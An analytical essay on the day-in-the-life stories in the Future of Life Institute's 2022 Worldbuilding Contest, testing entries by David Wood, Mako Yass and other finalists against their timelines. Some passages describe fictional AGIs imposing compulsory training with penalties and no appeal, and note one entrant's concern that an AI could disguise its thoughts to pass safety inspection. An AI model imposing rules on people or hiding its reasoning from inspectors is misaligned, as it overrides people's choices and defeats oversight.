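# Day-in-the-life stories in the Future of Life Institute's Worldbuilding Contest

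## The contest and what it asked of the stories

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held the Worldbuilding Contest in the first half of 2022. FLI asked individuals and teams to design a hopeful and believable version of the year 2045 in which artificial general intelligence existed. Every entry had to include two short stories, each following one person through a single day.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Filan (2025), who interviewed FLI's Anthony Aguirre for a podcast, counted it among the oldest and most prominent organisations working on whether humanity will survive advanced AI. Filan also mentioned its open letter on pausing AI development and its efforts to improve the European Union's AI Act. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the January 2022 announcement, describes reducing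 risk as only half of FLI's mission. The other half, which a contest for cheerful futures fits more closely, is to promote uses of technology that benefit all life on Earth.

FLI gave four aims in its announcement. It wanted to get people thinking more positively about the future. It hoped the entries would contain ideas for its own policy work and for projects it could run or fund. It wanted to find collaborators outside its usual network, especially creative people. It also wanted material for better public messages about AI, because it thought warnings alone worked badly. The stories had most to do with the first aim, since FLI was considering publishing some of them in prominent outlets and working with screenwriters and film-makers on fiction set in the winning worlds.

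Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as a person across nearly all mental tasks. Entrants could interpret the term for themselves, and their interpretations varied widely. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, described one finalist's world with a single AGI connected to nearly every human brain, and another's with more than a thousand AGIs, each a kind of digital person.

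Worldbuilding means constructing a detailed and consistent imagined world, usually as the setting for stories. Aguirre used Star Wars as an example in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast interview with two of the people behind the contest. The Star Wars world has rules: there is a Force, travel faster than light is easy, and AI is apparently hard, since the robots are only about as clever as people. A viewer would be surprised if something from Star Trek turned up in it. Film studios build such worlds to tell stories in them, whereas FLI wanted to use the stories to help study the worlds themselves.

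### Plausible worlds and the seven ground rules

On its project page, *Worldbuilding competition*, the Future of Life Institute explained that a world had to be believable and internally consistent but did not have to be the most probable one. Aguirre added in the interview that it should obey the laws of physics and contain only technology that could exist by 2045. Aguirre acknowledged that nobody would end up living in any of these worlds, because events are too unpredictable, but argued that a society with a goal still gets closer to it than a society without one.

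An entrant could therefore choose an unlikely course of events, as long as every step was believable. This is a much easier test than a forecast has to pass. An entrant who described a pleasant day was claiming that such a day could happen, without estimating how likely it was.

The freedom had limits, because every entry had to accept seven facts about its world:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has been around for five years or more.
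- Technology is moving fast, and AI is changing one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China keep up a stable but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players too.
- There have been difficulties, but no major war and no other global catastrophe.
- The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects are good.

Most of these rules limit how much the world can change apart from AI. Aguirre said in the Future of Life Institute interview that the organisers wanted AI to be the one great change, so they kept geopolitics roughly as it was in 2022. Aguirre acknowledged some tension between a technology that can replace most human labour and a world that still looks familiar, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job. FLI likewise said, in a note added to the announcement on 21 January, that the rules fixed a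 peaceful outcome in advance and were meant to make people work out how the world had got there. Wood (2022), an entrant, found the rules attractive in *A year-by-year timeline to 2045*, but several readers of the announcement doubted that a world with AGI could stay so calm.

Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, said in the interview that 2045 was chosen because most people alive in 2022 could expect to see it, which makes it easier to picture than a very distant future, where almost everything is open to reinvention. Aguirre gave a slightly contrasting reason. He said that people who start from the present tend to change it only a little in one direction, and that a jump of more than twenty years forces them to accept that things will be quite different.

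### Dates, judging and prizes

The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on 15 April. This was early in the recent history of AI. *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported the close of entries alongside news of DALL-E 2, a system that made pictures from text prompts, and PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes. FLI named the finalists in May and planned to announce the winners on 15 June, but the announcement came about two weeks late. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a notice from a Cambridge research centre whose joint team took a second prize, is dated 30 June, and *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced the full list on 1 July.

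FLI counted 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries. Teams averaged just under two and a half people, counting those who entered alone as teams. Twenty teams, about one in seven, became finalists, and Jones (2022) also reported five honourable mentions in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*.

Reviewers read all the applications and passed the best to a panel of judges. FLI then posted the finalists' entries online with feedback forms, inviting the public to comment on which worlds seemed plausible and which seemed desirable. The comments went to the judges, FLI's staff and the entrants. Yelizarova said in the Future of Life Institute interview that the judges planned to use this feedback when ranking the finalists.

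FLI did not give the stories a share of the marks in any of these accounts. The ranked prizes went to whole worldbuilds, meaning complete entries with all their parts. A high placing is therefore weak evidence about the quality of an entry's stories, because the judges may have admired its timeline or video instead. Only the discretionary prizes could reward a single part, and Aguirre gave the example of a film that a judge happened to love.

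The announcement set out this scale:

| Prize | Number | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Judges' discretion | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $10,000 |

The ranked prizes come to $60,000, and the discretionary ones bring the total to $70,000 at most. Yet the announcement's headline gave a figure of $100,000, and IEEE Spectrum reported up to $140,000. A bonus for teams, which Aguirre described in the interview, probably explains the difference. FLI did not want people to enter alone just to avoid splitting the money, so the prizes grew with the size of the team and doubled for a team of five. A team of five that won first prize would share $40,000, or $8,000 each, while a lone winner would get $20,000. If every prize, including the discretionary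 ones, went to a team of five, the total would be the $140,000 that IEEE Spectrum reported. The $100,000 in the headline seems to have been a round figure between the two extremes, since the total depended on who won.

(With eighteen ranked prizes for twenty finalists, nearly everyone on the shortlist could expect some money.)

### The four parts of an entry

The first part was a timeline from 2022 to 2045. For each year, entrants had to supply at least two events, such as an invention or a treaty, and one figure, such as a rise in GDP. Judges would mark down a timeline covering fewer than 23 years, and FLI would disqualify one covering fewer than ten.

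In the second part, entrants answered FLI's questions in writing, mostly in under 250 words each. The first question was how the world had kept AGI safe and under control, so entrants had to deal with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Other questions concerned power: whether one AI system dominated the rest, how the world had avoided an arms race, who made national decisions in the United States, the EU and China, and how governments controlled new technology. Two were about inequality, in wealth and in life expectancy, and two were about human rights, in the United States and in a country the entrant chose. Entrants also had to describe a major problem that AI had solved, a new social institution, a new technology other than AI, a sector that AI had transformed, and a trend in how people found fulfilment.

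That makes fourteen questions, the number given in the announcement. In *Timeline to 2045*, Wood (2022) described thirteen, each with a 250-word limit, although the announcement had allowed 500 words for the question on national decision-making. Wood's first seven questions match FLI's first seven in subject and order, with small differences in wording, so the missing question must be one of the later ones. FLI probably revised the list between January and April.

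The third part was a media piece, which could be a picture, a video, music or anything else that was not text. It had to be made for the contest and last no longer than five minutes. Yelizarova's reason for it was that so much of the rest was writing. Some commenters on the announcement were put off because they could write but had no talent for art. One planned to feed prompts to an image generator until it produced something passable. The requirement suited the bonus for teams, since few people can write policy, fiction and music equally well.

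### The brief for the stories

The fourth part was a pair of day-in-the-life stories. Each had to be 750 to 1,000 words long and recount one day in 2045 in the life of one person, who could live anywhere in the world. The two stories could follow the same person or different people. FLI set no other requirements for plot, tone or style.

The two stories could total at most 2,000 words, while the written answers could run to well over 3,000. In 1,000 words, a writer can fit a few scenes and a handful of inventions, but must leave out most of the world.

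In its announcement, the Future of Life Institute also asked for the stories to cohere with the other three parts of the entry, and gave as an example a story that mentions or explains an institution or technology from the written answers. The link can be as small as one word, as in the entry Wood published. In one written answer, Wood explained that the AI systems of rival companies had merged by the 2040s, so that people no longer named them separately and spoke only of "the AGI" or "AGI". Wood's stories, *A day in the life of Asimov, 2045* and *A day in the life of Patricia, 2045*, use the word the same way. When Patricia learns on her 115th birthday that the celebrations will not clash with her golf, the next words are "Thank AGI!" This will seem like a mild joke about religion to readers who don't know from the written answers that AGI is a single merged system that everybody depends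 on.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Yelizarova said the stories were meant to give a world colour and make it come alive. She expected work on each part of an entry to help with the others, with work on the questions informing the stories and the timeline.

Aguirre expected more from the stories, partly because of an earlier experiment. In 2019 FLI brought 40 or 50 people together for the Augmented Intelligence Summit, where they built a future world under similar ground rules, wrote and discussed stories set in it, and played the parts of people who lived there. One idea from the meeting was an AI assistant with a legal duty to act in its user's interest, like the duty a doctor or lawyer owes a client. Aguirre said that this led to two published papers, and that FLI would probably not have thought along those lines otherwise. The precedent is encouraging, but it doesn't show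 how much the stories contributed, because the participants did several other things at the same meeting.

Aguirre used the example of a self-driving car to argue for stories in particular. People discussing the future in the abstract might agree that it will have such cars and move on, but a writer who puts a character in one has to decide who owns it, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on the people inside.

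## How one person's day tests a described future

Aguirre's example of the self-driving car illustrates a method that some AI researchers were already using. *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), from the research group AI Impacts, describes a plan to write concrete histories of the future to check whether abstract opinions about AI had any believable instance. Writers would draft a history, ask for comments on its realism, and keep revising it until the criticisms died down. Kokotajlo's *Vignettes workshop* (2021) gave examples of useful criticism for a two-day meeting that June, such as asking whether the US government wouldn't do something at that point in the story, or why and how twenty nations would promise one another not to build a certain kind of AI.

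Sometimes a failed attempt to write a story is useful. Kokotajlo later led the work on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI far surpasses people by the end of 2027. The team wrote that working out the whole scenario made them notice questions they had not considered. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, gave an example in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026). They wanted a happy ending that would hold up even if a slowdown of two or three months was too short to solve alignment, but after trying for a while they could not make the international politics realistic. Lifland thought this was worth knowing, though the failure may reflect the writers' limits rather than show that such an ending is unrealistic.

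Those histories follow governments and companies. A day-in-the-life story covers much less ground, and a reader can test it against the rest of its entry in four steps:

1. Take one general claim from the timeline or the written answers, such as "AI has improved education".
2. Find the person in the story whom the claim affects, and the scene where it does so.
3. Note everything the writer had to settle to get through that scene: who gives the orders, what refusal costs, who has access and who goes without, what hurts.
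4. Look up each detail in the other parts of the entry, where it may have a match, a contradiction or no counterpart at all.

Looking up details elsewhere in an entry is tedious, but a reader who skips it will fault authors for omitting things they included. David Wood's entry is good for practice because he published both stories in full, along with his timeline and answers.

### Asimov's compulsory training

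In the written answer on fulfilment, Wood explains that by the late 2030s most people have stopped looking for paid work and live on a "universal citizens' dividend". They pursue music, mathematics, sport and online worlds. The AGI, which Wood calls "a wonderful coach", keeps them interested with careful prompting.

Asimov, a man in his early twenties at most, spends his day with the coach and enjoys all of it. In the morning a tutor helps him with DeepMath, a branch of mathematics that AIs discovered. In the afternoon he has to gather twigs, light a fire and cook mushrooms and root vegetables without modern technology, in case the AGI ever stops working or disappears.

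He also has to attend training, as does everyone over the age of three. From the age of ten, people train for seven hours a day, 72 days a year, which adds up to 504 hours, or roughly a quarter of a full-time job. Anyone who loses concentration may have to stay for up to two more hours. People who don't attend, or who do worse than expected, gradually lose privileges. They get less time in the newest virtual worlds, a journey from Cambridge to Lagos takes them longer, and their food is slightly less tasty.

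These punishments are mild, but only a very powerful system could impose them, because it would need each person's training record and control over their transport, meals and entertainment. A government that fines parents for truancy needs far less information and control. A reader of the answer on fulfilment wouldn't expect this, because a coach who prompts people sounds like one they can ignore.

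In the story, Wood writes only that the sessions "were mandated" and doesn't say who mandated them. In the timeline entry for 2039, Wood records that the AGI established the training for all citizens so that they would keep their survival skills.

This is hard to square with two of the written answers. In one, Wood explains that different regions put the AGI to different purposes, depending on the policies of local political leaders. In another, the European Union has a "house of AI" that reviews proposed laws and suggests amendments, while human politicians keep the final decision. The accounts could still fit together if the AGI proposed the training and each parliament approved it. But then every region in the world adopted the same 72 days, and Wood mentions no vote anywhere. The politicians would also have been judging a proposal from a system that, by the 2038 entry, had improved itself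 far beyond human comprehension. (It does write educational material to explain its ideas.)

In answering FLI's question about rights, Wood argues that people have more liberty in 2045, with real choices about their lifestyle, beliefs, bodies and families. In return, they have given up supposed rights to pollute, to restrict their daughters' education, and to experiment with technology before a full safety analysis. The freedom to skip training is in neither list. Compulsion alone need not violate anyone's rights, since the UN declaration that FLI's question referred to makes elementary schooling compulsory. But Asimov's training lasts for life, and Wood provides no court, ombudsman or election through which an adult could object to it.

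Some adults presumably would. The timeline puts opposition to AGI at 0.1% of the world's population in 2038, or at least eight million people if the population is eight billion or more. Asimov doesn't seem to know any of them. Everyone he knows looks forward to training, and he is proud that he has never had to stay late. The rule therefore burdens him least. A day in the life of somebody on the slow transport to Lagos would have been a harder test of the same world.

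### Patricia and the copy of her husband

In Wood's timeline, people can meet lifelike simulations of the long dead in shared virtual reality by 2041, including musicians, politicians, royalty, saints and the founders of religions. In a written answer, meetings with the simulated founders lead to an unexpected revival of religion. The people simulated are all public figures, and a system could build their simulations largely from public records.

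James, Patricia's husband, was a private man who died of cancer in 2003. To include him in a scene, Wood had to decide where the material about him would come from. In the story, an AGI agent talks to everyone alive who remembers James and goes through Patricia's memories while she sleeps. On her 115th birthday, her family takes her to a virtual concert, where she sees a familiar silhouette in the shadows.

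Patricia agreed to cooperate with the agent after Byron, her great-grandson, persuaded her. But the silhouette takes her by surprise, which suggests that nobody had told her plainly what the memories were for. James had been dead for more than forty years and could not consent. Memories of nearly half a century of marriage would also include children, friends and neighbours, and nobody in the story asks for their consent either.

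The only safeguard for all this is Byron's promise to Patricia that if the AGI finds any "naughty" memories, it will never tell anyone. He is joking, but Wood's written answers contain a serious version of the same promise. Wood describes pervasive surveillance for breaches of the rules on dangerous technology, which the public accepted after learning that it would give no inappropriate advantage to anyone with access to the data. That may be a good answer about weapons, but it doesn't cover a loving relative who wants to recreate a dead man from his widow's memories. The answer on rights doesn't mention privacy, although the UN declaration protects it.

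At first, Patricia isn't sure she is ready. She feels joy, fear, excitement "and even a little disgust". Her family withdraws so that she can decide whether to turn away or call the figure forward. Before she does either, it speaks her name in the way only James could. A summary of benefits could accurately say that "bereaved people can meet simulations of those they have lost", but it would omit her disgust and the fact that the simulation spoke before she had decided.

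Wood clearly meant readers to notice the disgust, because he put it in Patricia's mind. It is harder to tell whether he meant them to notice that the copy pre-empts her decision, since he closes by presenting the moment as the end of a long wait. The missing right of appeal in "Asimov" looks less deliberate, because the timeline presents the training as an achievement and nobody in the story questions the AGI's right to impose it. But Asimov's partner Angela does joke about whether the AGI will let him out on time, and Wood lists the penalties first among the reasons why people are "happy to participate", which is odd enough to be deliberate.

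When a character feels the problem, the author has evidently thought about it, but when only the reader does, the author may have overlooked it or run out of words. Mako Yass, another entrant, wrote in *Appendix to a safe path* that fiction had left too little room for the implementation details. It is therefore safer to ask the author about a gap in a story than to take it as proof that the author had no answer.

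### Dates, sums and a hit song

Some checks need only arithmetic. The table compares details from the two stories with each other and with the timeline.

| Detail in the stories | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attend training on 20% of days | 72 ÷ 365 = 19.7% | Fits |
| Patricia turns 115 | Born in 1930; the timeline has a person of 135 by 2043 | Fits |
| A 48-year marriage ended in 2003 | Wedding in about 1955, when Patricia was about 25 | Fits |
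| Angela, 85, was last pregnant in the 1990s | Born in about 1960, so in her thirties | Fits |
| Angela has had menopause reversal | Commonplace in the timeline by 2039 | Fits |
| Artificial wombs are "completely reliable" | The timeline has the first such birth in 2044 | Doubtful |

The artificial wombs are the only real problem. Angela recommends them for her own baby when the oldest child born from one is less than two years old. Perhaps AGI can establish their reliability that quickly, but Wood would have to explain how. Changing the date slightly would also fix the problem.

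The timeline also implies a death that Wood may not have intended. The first person to reach 125 does so in 2032, and the first to reach 130 does so in 2038. Anyone who turned 125 in 2032 would have turned 130 in 2037, so either the first record-holder died before then, just as the anti-ageing treatments were spreading, or Wood was off by a year. Both readings are consistent with his written answer, which says that very few people die.

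Sums like these show that an author has been careful. They are no evidence that menopause reversal or mindphones could exist by 2045.

One detail of the story can already be checked. Patricia wakes to Byron's version of his favourite song from 2026, one of the first chart-toppers written by an AI alone. Wood's prediction was nearly right. *AI music tops local chart* (Pyo, 2026) reports that a rock ballad called "The Adult I Dreamed Of" reached No. 1 on Melon's Top 100, the most closely watched chart in South Korea, on 13 November 2026. Two human songwriters wrote the words, used an AI service, Suno, to make the melody, arrangement and vocals, and then refined the result.

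Songs that are more likely to be entirely AI-generated have been less successful. "Rubberz", apparently the first AI-generated hit on the main US chart, had climbed to No. 58 by August, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026). An AI-generated country song topped a US download chart in 2025, but about a thousand sales are enough to appear on that chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

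One good guess is little reason to trust the rest of the timeline, in which the G7 turned into a group of sixteen democracies in 2023. Wood left out chart rules and royalties for the song, which are more interesting than the guess. Australia's recording industry decided in August 2026 to bar wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts, according to ABC News' *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026). The industry's international federation had already issued guidelines requiring a song to be "substantially human made" to qualify. Pyo found that the two songwriters in Korea earn money from distribution but no songwriting royalties, because the country's copyright association has not registered the song.

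None of these disputes appears in Wood's story, where the song is a ringtone. If he had written about a singer who lost work to it, he would have had to decide who earned the money and whether the song could compete.

### The doctor in Accra

Harmonic AGI is an entry by Earthstar One, Ricketts and colleagues, a team from the United States and Jamaica. Its two stories are about Pale Fox, an American man, and Dr Akosua, an African woman, both 45. Dr Akosua's story, *A Day in The Life*, is written as an interview in a magazine for young Africans. She is chief biological engineer at an institute in Accra that watches for new diseases with the help of an AI research scientist, ABREWA.

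The doctor chose her career partly out of anger. During the Covid pandemic, talk of testing vaccines in Africa convinced her that the West still saw Africans as "guinea pigs". Her institute now collects data from 100 million patients through medicine kiosks and uses it to improve ABREWA. She doesn't mention whether the patients agree to this. African scientists run the research, which addresses part of her complaint, but a patient at a kiosk might still feel like a guinea pig. The team did consider privacy in principle, since the written answers from Harmonic AGI include it among the things that a healthy range of AI systems must keep improving.

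The interview is more revealing about work. ABREWA has taken over tedious data processing, yet the doctor has barely slept for days because a fungus is threatening medicinal herbs and a huge dust storm is coming. A general claim that AI relieves scientists of drudgery would leave this out. But she is a poor source on consent, because a senior manager talking to a magazine has good reason to leave out complaints. One of the 100 million patients would have had less reason to do so.

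### Whether better questions would do the same job

Fiction is mostly unnecessary for finding these gaps. FLI could have asked each entrant to name a rule that binds everybody, and to explain who made it, what happens to people who break it and where they can appeal. Wood would then have had to deal with the training directly. The clearest statement of who set up the training is one sentence in the timeline, and the story is vaguer.

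But a questionnaire covers only the problems its writers think to ask about. FLI asked which human rights were less respected in 2045, and Wood answered with the lost "right" to pollute. The question was sensible, but his answer mentioned neither the training nor the memory-reading. Few people drafting questions about AGI in 2022 would have thought to ask whether disobedient citizens get blander food, or whether a copy of a dead husband may speak before his widow has decided to meet him. Wood came up with both because he needed things to happen to two people over the course of a day.

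Once a writer has found a question through a story, a questionnaire is the better way to put it to everybody else, because each entrant then has to answer it. It is impossible to tell from the contest how many questions would have gone unasked without the stories, because FLI required both stories and answers from every team, so no group answered the questions without writing fiction.

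## What the finalists' stories conveyed and left out

Each team had to decide what to tell through a character's day and what to explain elsewhere in its entry. Several prize-winners later discussed these decisions in interviews with FLI. Mako Yass, who won first prize, also published a long appendix to his entry in which he acknowledged its gaps, errors and jokes.

The winning entries are easy to confuse because they have had more than one name. Yass's world won as "Bridging Demonstration", but its title is "To Light" in *Imagine A World* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's notes to his interview. The table uses the numbers by which readers knew the finalists before the results.

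| Entry | Other names | Authors | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Light | Bridging Demonstration, World-281 | Mako Yass | First |
| Core Central | Meraki, World-313 | John Burden, Jessica Bland, Henry Shevlin, Lara Mani, Catherine Richards, Beba Cibralic, Clarissa Rios Rojas | Joint second |
| Digital Nations | World-165 | Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley, Tracey Kamande | Third |
| Hall of Mirrors | World-429 | Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin, Bryce Hidysmith | Third |

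### The people who refuse the pill

In Yass's 2045, dove-shaped drones deliver Brightmoss, a free pill that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. People can also undergo "tempering", Yass's word for moving a human mind into a sturdier form where it can live indefinitely.

Yass set one story, "Every Last One Chooses", in a retreat without screens, where people distrust the pill. The other, "A dawn", takes place six days into a posthuman life. The decision whether to accept treatment falls between the two stories. Yass considers it the biggest problem left once AI is safe, since people are free to refuse, grow old and die. Interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on his world, he called every such loss "a bit of a tragedy".

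Yass credited *Terra Ignota*, a series of partly utopian novels by a historian, with teaching him to take a future in which things go well, find the tensions that remain, and build the story around them. This is sound advice for a storyteller, since a contented person's day has little plot, but it can distort the picture of a society. When the interviewer asked whether the conflict was a small feature of a mostly harmonious world, Yass agreed and admitted that he had "never really communicated that". One of his two stories is devoted to the holdouts, although very few people in his world live like them.

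The retreat is also unusual because, by 2037, the average user of virtual reality in this world spends almost 90% of the waking day in it, through a headset the size of ordinary glasses. People who give up screens therefore give up most of what their contemporaries do all day. Yass could have shown how rare they are with a phrase such as "the last village in the valley without screens", so the word limit is a poor excuse for this omission.

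A man in the retreat story calls Brightmoss "Apophys", after a flesh-eating fungus. In Yass's world, early reports noted a superficial resemblance between the two. People in the retreats turned this into a warning about side effects that never occur, and many people die because they believe it. Wagner, a fellow finalist, described the pill as "a symbiotic fungal organism" in a guide to the entries, *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. Yass then explained in the comments that the flesh-eating fungus was only a story that people tell in the retreats.

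Wagner may have had other reasons for the description, since the pill is a living thing, but Yass evidently thought the rumour could mislead people. A 1,000-word story set entirely within a community of believers has little room for a character who knows better. A reader who accepts the rumour will also think the holdouts are prudent, while Yass thinks the opposite.

"A dawn" posed a different difficulty, because nobody can yet know what it is like to be tempered. When the interviewer found him vaguer about tempering than about the pill, Yass gave this as his reason for having "no concrete ideas" about the process. Day six therefore seems a sensible choice, since somebody who changed so recently can still compare the new life with the old one.

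### What Yass saved for the appendix

Both stories are set after the most dangerous part of Yass's history, the years in which people make AI safe. He proposed that researchers learn to read an AI system's predictions of what would happen after its release, so that a prediction of disaster would frighten governments into cooperating on safety.

Yass feared that readers would miss how much of this he had worked out. He expected many to take the proposal as a symbol for whatever research into the inner workings of AI systems eventually achieves. "Maybe it should be read that way!" he added, but he had built the entry around a specific plan and wanted people to discuss it.

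The worry is reasonable because readers of science fiction learn not to ask how the spaceship's engine works, and they can't easily tell a serious proposal from decoration. Tempering and the safety test may seem equally well developed in the story, though Yass had a detailed plan for the test and none for tempering.

A higher word limit would have helped only a little. Yass ran into the limit, and after he later revised and slightly expanded both stories, he thought they were much more coherent. But the appendix is far longer than the two stories could have been, and much of it is technical argument that no character could plausibly recite.

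Yass deliberately saved the grimmest risks for the appendix because he thought it irresponsible to discuss them in material for the public. Other omissions came from the deadline. Before submitting, he realised that a capable AI might disguise its thoughts well enough to pass inspection. This worried him, but he put it aside to finish. The entry also accidentally implied at first that the inspection could reliably show whether an AI was safe, and he later got permission to correct it. Readers who had only the entry could not tell whether he had left something out deliberately, run out of time to address it, or not known about it.

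The errors he admitted are mostly small. His robots for arresting people have winches, which are unnecessary and could strangle someone. He also thought he had made people wait too long for free tempering ("Complete goof").

In one of the entry's more important jokes, an international convention agrees on a method for combining everybody's preferences after a week of relaxed discussion. Yass didn't expect this to happen, and wrote that he "never stopped laughing" at the line. He included it because he preferred a self-fulfilling prophecy of compromise to one of endless dispute. But the peace of 2045 depends on somebody solving this problem, and Yass told the interviewer that the theory behind it needs much more development, as quickly as possible. A reader who took the line at face value would think one of the hardest political questions in the entry was settled.

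### Giving an AI a face

In Core Central, the most powerful actor is a supercomputer under Antarctica. It directs a hierarchy of other AI systems, the Cores, which look after continents, regions and fields such as health. By 2043 every government has built the system into its work. According to CSER, most people rarely notice the Cores because they are too alien and distant to deal with, so an accurate story about an ordinary day in this world could leave out the AI that runs it.

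The team's solution was the Avatars, which are often embodied and jovial and work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. A character can argue with an Avatar doctor but not with a machine in Antarctica. However, a reader who likes the doctor has learned little about the Cores, because Avatars are meant to seem more familiar than the systems behind them.

Avatars also constantly exchange information with the Cores and receive instructions from them, so what a patient tells an Avatar therapist may reach the planet's administration. A therapy scene would be a good place to show whether the patient knows this and can object.

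Burden, Shevlin and Mani spoke for the team in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on Core Central. One of them said that while writing he had implicitly assumed people could opt out of the data collection, but that those who opted in might get more benefits, which would give everyone a strong incentive to do so. Refusing would then put people at a disadvantage, much as it does in Wood's world, where it means slower journeys and blander food. Because the assumption stayed implicit, it doesn't help readers learn what people would lose by refusing.

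In one of the team's stories, people argue against joining the system and fight to keep independent local AIs, even though these are less intelligent. When the interviewer asked what would become of these people, the team hoped that somebody would address the cause of their discontent, but said that no system pleases everyone and left the problem for after 2045.

The Nairobi team behind Digital Nations, by contrast, made its AGIs into people. In a speech quoted in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*, an AGI from one of the team's stories explains that its kind came from a digital copy of the structure of the human brain and grew up with "constant positive human interaction", as a human infant does. The speech takes only a few lines to explain where AGI came from and why it is friendly.

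The speaker, however, is an AGI whose upbringing succeeded. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* episode on Digital Nations mentions that people in this world tried several ways of raising AGIs, and that highly controlling nurseries produced stunted or even suicidal ones. An AGI from one of those nurseries would have described a very different childhood. Whitaker called the liberal upbringing a bet. Asked what he would think if a strict one turned out to work better, he said he found this hard to believe but was open to correction.

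The team also made its AGIs anxious when they process information too fast, and reluctant to upgrade themselves because it would disturb their sense of who they are. Whitaker said the team needed something to prevent runaway growth in intelligence, and reasoned by analogy with people who need a break from thinking hard. A story could make this anxiety more vivid than a written answer could, but that would not make real AI systems any more likely to have it.

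Rebecca Rapple, a solo finalist from Portland, Oregon, imagined an AGI named TAI that is connected to nearly every human brain. According to *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*, people in her world earn Contribucks, a currency that loses value the longer they keep it, through positive social contributions. They also share one another's experiences through TAI in an ecstatic group experience called COMMUNITAS. Humans do not directly control TAI, but they trust it, and TAI has stated that "she loves every soul".

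That statement works as reassurance in a summary, but in a scene somebody has to hear it and decide whether to believe it. The most interesting listener would be one of the few people without a connection, who might also be too ill to contribute and whose savings would shrink every week.

### Music that no human could write

Hall of Mirrors has only one AGI, Siren, which DeepMind keeps under heavy quarantine. The company releases some of Siren's music on the assumption that music is not normally a threat to human survival, but listeners still undergo screening beforehand and monitoring afterwards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on this world, Vassar said that one of the two stories is about producing a piece of Siren's music and the other is about consuming it.

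Hidysmith, who wrote both stories, could not compose music of superhuman quality, but in prose he could describe what a listener feels and leave the notes to the reader's imagination. He also made music for the team's media piece, where the audience would hear the actual notes. Wagner admired both the "beautifully-written" story and the music for exploring what such art might be like to experience. This praise is for Hidysmith's writing and composing, and is not evidence about whether an AI could produce such music.

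Vassar wanted the stories to suggest this world's extreme instability, even though their characters live very calm lives. The screening of listeners is a neat way to convey both, because it implies danger without a disaster. But calm stories can also leave a lot out. The interviewer enjoyed these stories but still found it hard to picture individual lives in this world, so he asked Vassar what it would be like to live there.

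Vassar's answer had enough material for several more day-in-the-life stories. The largest group of people live in a Chinese media bubble, where machines watch them and help them express gratitude to their parents in the prescribed way. Perhaps the second largest group is the hundreds of millions of people whom AI keeps trapped in pornographic worlds and effectively controls. Most office work is pure office politics, and AI therapists help employees recover from it. Because of the therapy, they kill themselves with drugs only a third or a quarter as often as people do today. Siren's music is a rare event by comparison, and neither story, as Vassar described them, is about the office or the pornographic worlds.

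He also put the chance that this society would fall apart well before 2045 at more than 70%, perhaps more than 80%. A story set in 2045 is a poor way to convey such odds because its characters have already survived.

### How the teams decided what to include

Mani gathered the Core Central team from two research centres in the same Cambridge building. The seven members first worked on their own parts, then tried to fit them together. Burden recalled that they enjoyed their conversations so much that they made no progress for a long time, until the deadline approached. They also disagreed about what desirable AI would look like. Shevlin thought having so many writers made the world more realistic, because it had no single clean story. The Future of Life Institute interviewer guessed that some of the team's unfinished discussions had become arguments among the world's inhabitants.

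Mani recalled that some of the team had spent years studying risks and had never tried to think optimistically about the future, so they held back for much of the process. They also worried that one central system would treat very different regions alike, so they gave communities their own subcores.

On the Hall of Mirrors team, Franklin advised Vassar on how much strangeness readers would accept. The biggest cut was a fraudulent 2032 US election that made the comedian Jon Stewart president. Vassar considered it realistic, but said that Franklin probably found it too political. Readers can take its absence from the entry as evidence of the team's caution, but not of what the team thought plausible.

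Whitaker and Findley had already spent a long time on Digital Nations when they decided that something was missing and invited Kamande, a science educator, to join them. They wanted a less Western perspective, and looked for important events that other audiences might overlook. In their timeline, Tonga becomes the first digital nation after rising seas force most of its people to leave. (Less than a year after the contest, the nearby state of Tuvalu announced a similar plan.)

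Kamande also acted in the team's video, playing Mama Akili, an AGI who invites people to join her digital nation. She told the Future of Life Institute interviewer that ideas like these would have seemed less abstract and closer to her own life if she had seen more African women explaining them. The video could show viewers immediately that an African woman was speaking, whereas a writer has to describe a character's appearance.

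### Whose days they were

The contest's 144 teams had to write 288 stories in total, so these few cannot show which kinds of people entrants preferred. Several of the protagonists live close to a turning point in their world's history. Yass chose people who refuse the pill and someone who has just become posthuman, and Hidysmith chose people who make or hear an AGI's music. Such characters let a writer explain the change quickly, but readers learn little from them about how everyone else spends an ordinary day.

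An Avatar's day would have been revealing for another reason. Avatars appear to have mental states, according to CSER, and Core Central would probably treat a malfunctioning part of the system as a cancer and remove it. One team member acknowledged in the interview that the team had made human survival a priority but "never included a value for the AI". Writing a story about an Avatar teacher hiding a fault would have forced the team to decide whether that was acceptable.

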